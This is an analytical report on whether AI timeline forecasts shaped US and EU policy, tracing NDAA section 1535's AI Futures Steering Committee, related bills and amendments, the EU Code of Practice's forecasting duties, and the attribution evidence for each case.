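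### Planning without settling the probability

For cheap measures, this rule usually leads to the same decision as RAND's advice to prepare for scenarios without first agreeing on how likely they are. Writing an emergency plan costs very little compared with the disaster it is for, so its threshold is low and almost any serious forecast exceeds it.

However, planners can't avoid probabilities altogether, because they have to leave some scenarios out, and calling one "plausible" means judging that its probability isn't negligible. Sarma and colleagues also warn that officials could justify almost any spending on safety by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Money spent on an unlikely scenario isn't available for present problems, and badly designed rules could favour large companies over new ones.

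Like participants in the AGI forum at the Capitol, Narayanan and Kapoor favour "no regret" policies. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists several, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection and requirements to report harmful incidents. If a measure is worth adopting even without a disaster, the probability of disaster needed to justify it is zero. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view of AI and that of "AI 2027". Both camps could still support an incident reporting rule.

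The science ministry can choose between its four-year and ten-year reviews in a similar way. Suppose an early review costs £2 million and an outdated law would cost the country £200 million if HLMI or full automation arrived before 2034. The early review is worth its cost if the chance of that happening is above 1%, or above 4% if the review would prevent the loss only one time in four. ESPAI's 2023 forecasts put the chance by 2034 at more than 20% for HLMI and slightly under 10% for full automation, so the ministry should choose the four-year review on either forecast. If it were considering a ban on training larger AI models, which might cost billions, it could easily reach opposite decisions depending on which forecast it used.

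## Laws and policies in which forecasts left a trace

In December 2025 the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to study the path to AGI. This is probably the closest any legislature has come to writing AI timelines into law, but there is little evidence that a particular forecast led to it.

The order is section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026. Congress passes such an act every year to set defence policy, and members attach many other provisions because it almost always becomes law. The 2026 act is 1,259 pages long (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). A vote for it is therefore poor evidence that a member had thought about AGI.

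### From a hearing to a bill

On 25 March 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, chaired a hearing on AI and cyber warfare. Jim Mitre of RAND told senators that security officials should plan for AGI because it was plausible and would matter so much (transcript, Senate Armed Services Committee, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, 2025). He asked what the government would do if, within a few years, a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers.

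Mitre gave no probability in his spoken testimony and called the pace of progress "uncertain and hotly debated". When Rounds asked how the Pentagon could make better use of private companies, Mitre said the main thing it lacked was "anticipating where AI might be in a couple of years' time", but he didn't suggest a committee to do this.

Four months later, on 31 July, Rounds introduced a U.S. Senate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), that would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" led by the Pentagon's second-highest civilian official and the country's second-highest military officer. The bill had one co-sponsor, a Democrat, according to AIP's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025).

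Rounds's bill cites no survey and gives no date for AGI. It also has no "findings", the opening section in which drafters often explain why Congress should act and could easily cite a forecast. The hearing may have led to the bill, but the only evidence is that the same senator took up the same subject soon afterwards.

Another possible source is a January 2025 memo to the incoming president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. It matches the bill's form more closely because it proposed an AGI steering committee. The think tank expected AGI "this year", partly because of Sam Altman's blog. If the memo inspired Rounds, the forecast behind his bill came partly from the head of an AI company. However, the shared name is weak evidence of a link because Washington has many steering committees.

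Even the date of Rounds's bill may be a poor guide to what prompted it. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved its draft of the whole defence act on 9 July, according to Lewis-Burke Associates' *Defense Policy Update* (2025). If that draft included a steering committee, Rounds's bill duplicated an existing provision, and whatever persuaded the provision's drafters must have happened before that approval.

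### What changed before it became law

In August 2025 Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, proposed a Pentagon initiative on advanced AI (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, 2025). It would have lasted ten years and reported to Congress every 180 days.

Moolenaar's text was also more specific about what officials should base their expectations on. They would have reviewed AI companies' risk documents and met leading developers and researchers in interviews, site visits and roundtables to "characterize and anticipate" what AI would be able to do. The text didn't list surveys or forecasting platforms, although officials could have consulted them. The bill that the House passed contained an initiative to study AI's effects on national security, according to BillTrack50, and Moolenaar's amendment was probably its source.

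Leaders of the two armed services committees then negotiated a joint text without a formal conference committee and released it on 8 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. It became law on 18 December. The table compares Rounds's bill with the final wording, which is listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

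| Subject | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| Progress to study | The "current trajectory" of AI that would support AGI | The "forecasted trajectory" of AI that could enable AGI, "across multiple time horizons" |
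| Policy to write | A strategy for adopting AGI | A policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, and for reducing its risks |
| Human control | "Ethical and policy guardrails" | Guardrails, plus an assessment of commanders' oversight and people's ability to override AI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Report to Congress | By 31 January 2027 | The same |
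| End of the committee | 31 December 2027 | The same |

The change from "current" to "forecasted" is the most direct trace of forecasting in the law. Rounds's committee could have described only the AI of 2026, but the final wording requires looking ahead. Kraus reads the section as requiring senior officials to forecast AI development. The public texts don't show who changed the word or why.

But Congress doesn't require officials to give a year, a probability or a range of expert opinion. They could divide the future into "near term" and "long term" without dates, as the United Nations panel did, and still comply.

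Removing the definition of AGI makes it even easier for the committee to give a vague answer. If it reports that AGI is unlikely before 2035, nobody will be able to check the forecast unless the committee adds its own definition, which it is free to do. Congress may have had a good reason to leave the definition out, since a definition in law is hard to amend and RAND's crisis exercises showed how easily officials disagree about the term.

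The law also reserves no seat for an outside forecaster. It names 13 senior posts, including the vice chiefs of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, and lets the secretary of defense add people from other parts of the department or from defence innovation centres. These officials could ask the Forecasting Research Institute for a briefing but are not required to.

### Groups that say they helped

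Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says it "helped shape both House and Senate versions" of section 1535, and that the final text combined ideas from section 1626 of the Senate's defence bill and section 235 of the House's. Elsewhere on the same page, the group claims different degrees of influence over other provisions, saying it "directly advocated" for one and helped another survive the final negotiations. These distinctions make its claim about section 1535 more believable than a general boast would be, though the group benefits from the credit.

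The group doesn't mention using a timeline survey. It describes the committee as analysing "trajectories and timelines", but of those two words, only "trajectories" is in the law. The group may have wanted timelines in the text, or it may have treated the two words as synonyms.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes a weaker claim. Its *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes principles from an earlier Apollo policy memo as "closely reflected" in section 1535 and two other sections. The wording may be similar because Congress read the memo, or because Apollo and Congress both drew on older Pentagon principles, which Apollo cites. Even if the memo did influence Congress, that would be evidence of influence by safety research rather than by forecasts, because the memo was about testing AI models and being able to shut them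 down.

### A committee with no public record

The Pentagon had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material from before the end of June that showed whether the Pentagon had done so or whether the committee had met. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent" in March, before the deadline.

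Congress didn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee or its meetings, so a lack of announcements isn't evidence that the Pentagon ignored the law. The same act also created a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models, but in that case the Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of the team reaching each main milestone.

Basumallik and colleagues also note that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Meeting once every three months, it might hold only three or four meetings before its report is due. The vice chiefs of the armed services have many other duties, so they may delegate the work to subordinates with narrower responsibilities. Those subordinates could write a report that meets the legal requirements but postpones the hard disagreements.

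On 3 March Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to suggest what the committee should study. Banks wrote that "many experts predict" that AI may soon match or surpass people at various tasks, including AI research (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). His letter is the nearest thing to a cited forecast in the public record of section 1535.

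He didn't name the experts or give a date. He wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow, and that the Pentagon should prepare for several possibilities. RAND and the 2026 safety report make the same argument for planning with scenarios, and it would hold equally well whether the median forecast was 2032 or 2047.

Most of his questions were about China. He asked how well the United States could predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release, and whether AI that improves itself could give one country a lasting lead. He also asked for a briefing within 60 days, or by early May. Whether his office received one isn't public.

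The report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part. Its references will show which forecasts the committee used, if any. The committee has no further report to deliver and can continue only until the end of 2027, five years before 2032, the median year for AGI among IST's national security specialists.

### Proposals for the next defence act

In March 2026 With Honor, a group that supports military veterans in Congress, sent senators its requests for the 2027 defence act. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) asks Congress to have the Pentagon's yearly report on China's military assess Chinese progress towards AGI, and to make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for threats from AGI.

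In June, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed an amendment similar to the second request but much longer. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief AI officer. It doesn't mention the steering committee that Congress had created six months earlier.

Harrigan's amendment would fix several weaknesses of section 1535. It would define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields, and would require the Pentagon to define tiers of AGI by their most dangerous abilities. At least half of the technical staff would need a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. The Pentagon would also have to rehearse crises and write plans for responding to them.

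Two clauses of the amendment come close to requiring AI timelines. One would require a classified database of Chinese military AI programmes with "assessed capability timelines". The other would require the Pentagon to teach its generals, admirals and senior civilians about the "projected trajectory" of AGI. If the second became law, thousands of military leaders might have to learn about a forecast. No survey team has come close to getting its forecasts to that many military leaders, but the course could use anyone's projection.

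The White House acted without waiting for the committee's report or the new act. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported on 29 September that Vice President JD Vance had presented the executive order and praised cooperation with AI companies over regulation. Vance had read "AI 2027" the year before, but that doesn't show that it influenced the order. The president then named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

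In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office". The head of that office has a seat on the steering committee by law. The Pentagon said it was changing only the office's name and not its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). A researcher who counted official uses of the word "superintelligence" would record a large rise that autumn, partly because of the new name.

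### Companies' own forecasts in the EU

The European Union asks for forecasts from the companies that build AI. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models.

A company that signs this chapter divides each serious risk into tiers. For biological weapons, for example, the lowest tier might be a model that explains textbook biology, and a higher one might be a model that helps a beginner make a virus. The company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates", but it has to explain its assumptions.

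The company includes the estimates in the safety framework it sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public may see only a summary of that framework, and the company can leave out sensitive material, so outsiders can't count on learning what it predicted or whether it was right.

This arrangement solves some of the problems that keep officials from using surveys. The forecast comes from people who know the company's plans, and it goes to a named office. It is also about an event that requires action, because the company must describe the protections it would need at each tier. If a company expects to reach its next biological tier within nine months, the AI Office knows roughly how long it has to find specialists who can check those protections.

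Companies define the tiers whose dates they forecast, so two companies could give the same date for very different abilities. A company may prefer a late date to avoid the questions that an early one would raise. It also partly controls the outcome, since it can delay a model or decide that a borderline test result belongs to the lower tier. The AI Office could discourage self-serving estimates by keeping every estimate and comparing it with what happened, which is easy to do for forecasts a year or two ahead.

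The drafters knew that AI forecasts and surveys existed, because they listed them as something companies could use. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, was one of the experts who led the drafting, and he could easily have told the others about forecasting research. But the measure doesn't depend on any survey's result, and would work the same way whether ESPAI's date for HLMI were 2035 or 2100.

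### Counting jobs already lost

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a prominent US bill, would collect data on past layoffs rather than forecasts of unemployment. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, and the department would publish the results.

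Figures like these would help forecasters. The economists surveyed by Karger's team expect AI to reduce employment substantially by 2050 if progress is rapid, and quarterly reports could show early whether that was starting to happen. The reports would be imperfect, because a company can blame AI for layoffs it wanted to make anyway, or avoid mentioning AI to protect its reputation. But a legislator who distrusts all forecasts can still vote to count AI-related layoffs, so a bill requiring this is probably easier to pass than one based on a predicted date.

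### A White House adviser rejects fast timelines

Officials can also use the apparent failure of a forecast to defend a policy. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote on social media that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that people worried about AI had expected one company's model to improve itself rapidly and leave its rivals far behind, but that several companies had models of similar ability.

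Sacks had a point about the fastest scenarios, because one company would probably have started to pull ahead if AI had been months away from improving itself. But close competition in 2025 was weak evidence about whether AGI would arrive by 2030, and none of the main surveys had predicted that one company would be far ahead that summer.

His argument fitted the administration's policy of light regulation but can't have caused it, because he wrote the post after the administration had adopted that policy. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and the administration had published its AI Action Plan, with Sacks among its signatories, in July.

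It is harder to say how many other officials shared his view. Mark Beall represents the AI Policy Network to Congress and was once the Pentagon's AI policy director, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr*. In an undated talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he said that many people in Washington were unaware that AGI could arrive soon or discounted the possibility. He knows the people he was describing, but he also wanted them to act, and his own timeline was short, at "perhaps" three years. He attributed the warnings about AGI mainly to the people who build AI and mentioned no survey.

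### A test of attribution

Timing and citations are weak evidence that a forecast influenced a policy. Timing can rule out influence, though, because officials can't have relied on a forecast that came after their decision.

Participants can explain what they were thinking. Their testimony is most convincing when it comes from an official who gains nothing by crediting a forecaster, and no such official has yet spoken publicly about section 1535.

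The hardest step is estimating what would have happened without the forecast. One way is to check whether people who faced the same events independently made the same choice. The House and Senate each wrote a provision on advanced AI in the summer of 2025, which suggests that some provision would have passed even if Rounds had never introduced his bill. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had recently startled both chambers with a cheap and capable model, which Rounds mentioned at his hearing. But Americans for Responsible Innovation says it worked on both provisions, so the two chambers weren't fully independent.

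The expectation that AGI could arrive within years very probably affected section 1535. Legislators who thought AGI was impossible, or a century away, would be unlikely to have ordered a report on it within 14 months. This influence is conceptual use, and it doesn't depend on any one survey. The table applies the four checks to each case.

| Case | Timing | Citation | Testimony | Without the forecast | Most likely role of forecasts |
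|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 | Surveys, company predictions and Mitre's warning all came first | None in the bill or the law | One advocacy group says it helped, but credits no forecast | Congress would probably have ordered some study of advanced AI, perhaps without naming AGI | General expectations shaped it; no sign that a survey caused it |
| Banks's letter | Written after the law passed | Unnamed "experts" | His own letter, which stresses uncertainty | He would probably have asked about China anyway | Mostly decoration |
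| Harrigan's amendment | Followed many forecasts and section 1535 | None | None in the text | With Honor had already asked for something similar | General expectations shaped it |
| EU code of practice | Surveys came first | Surveys in general, as an optional source | The code doesn't credit a forecast | Companies would still have set risk tiers, but might not have had to date them | Forecasting as a method shaped it; no particular date did |
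| Hawley and Warner's jobs bill | Followed many forecasts of job losses | Its reporting duty rests on past layoffs | None that credits a survey | Reports of layoffs were reason enough | Little or none |
| Sacks's dismissal | Came after the main policy decisions | Predictions of a rapid take-off, which he rejected | His own post | The administration had already chosen light regulation | Decoration |
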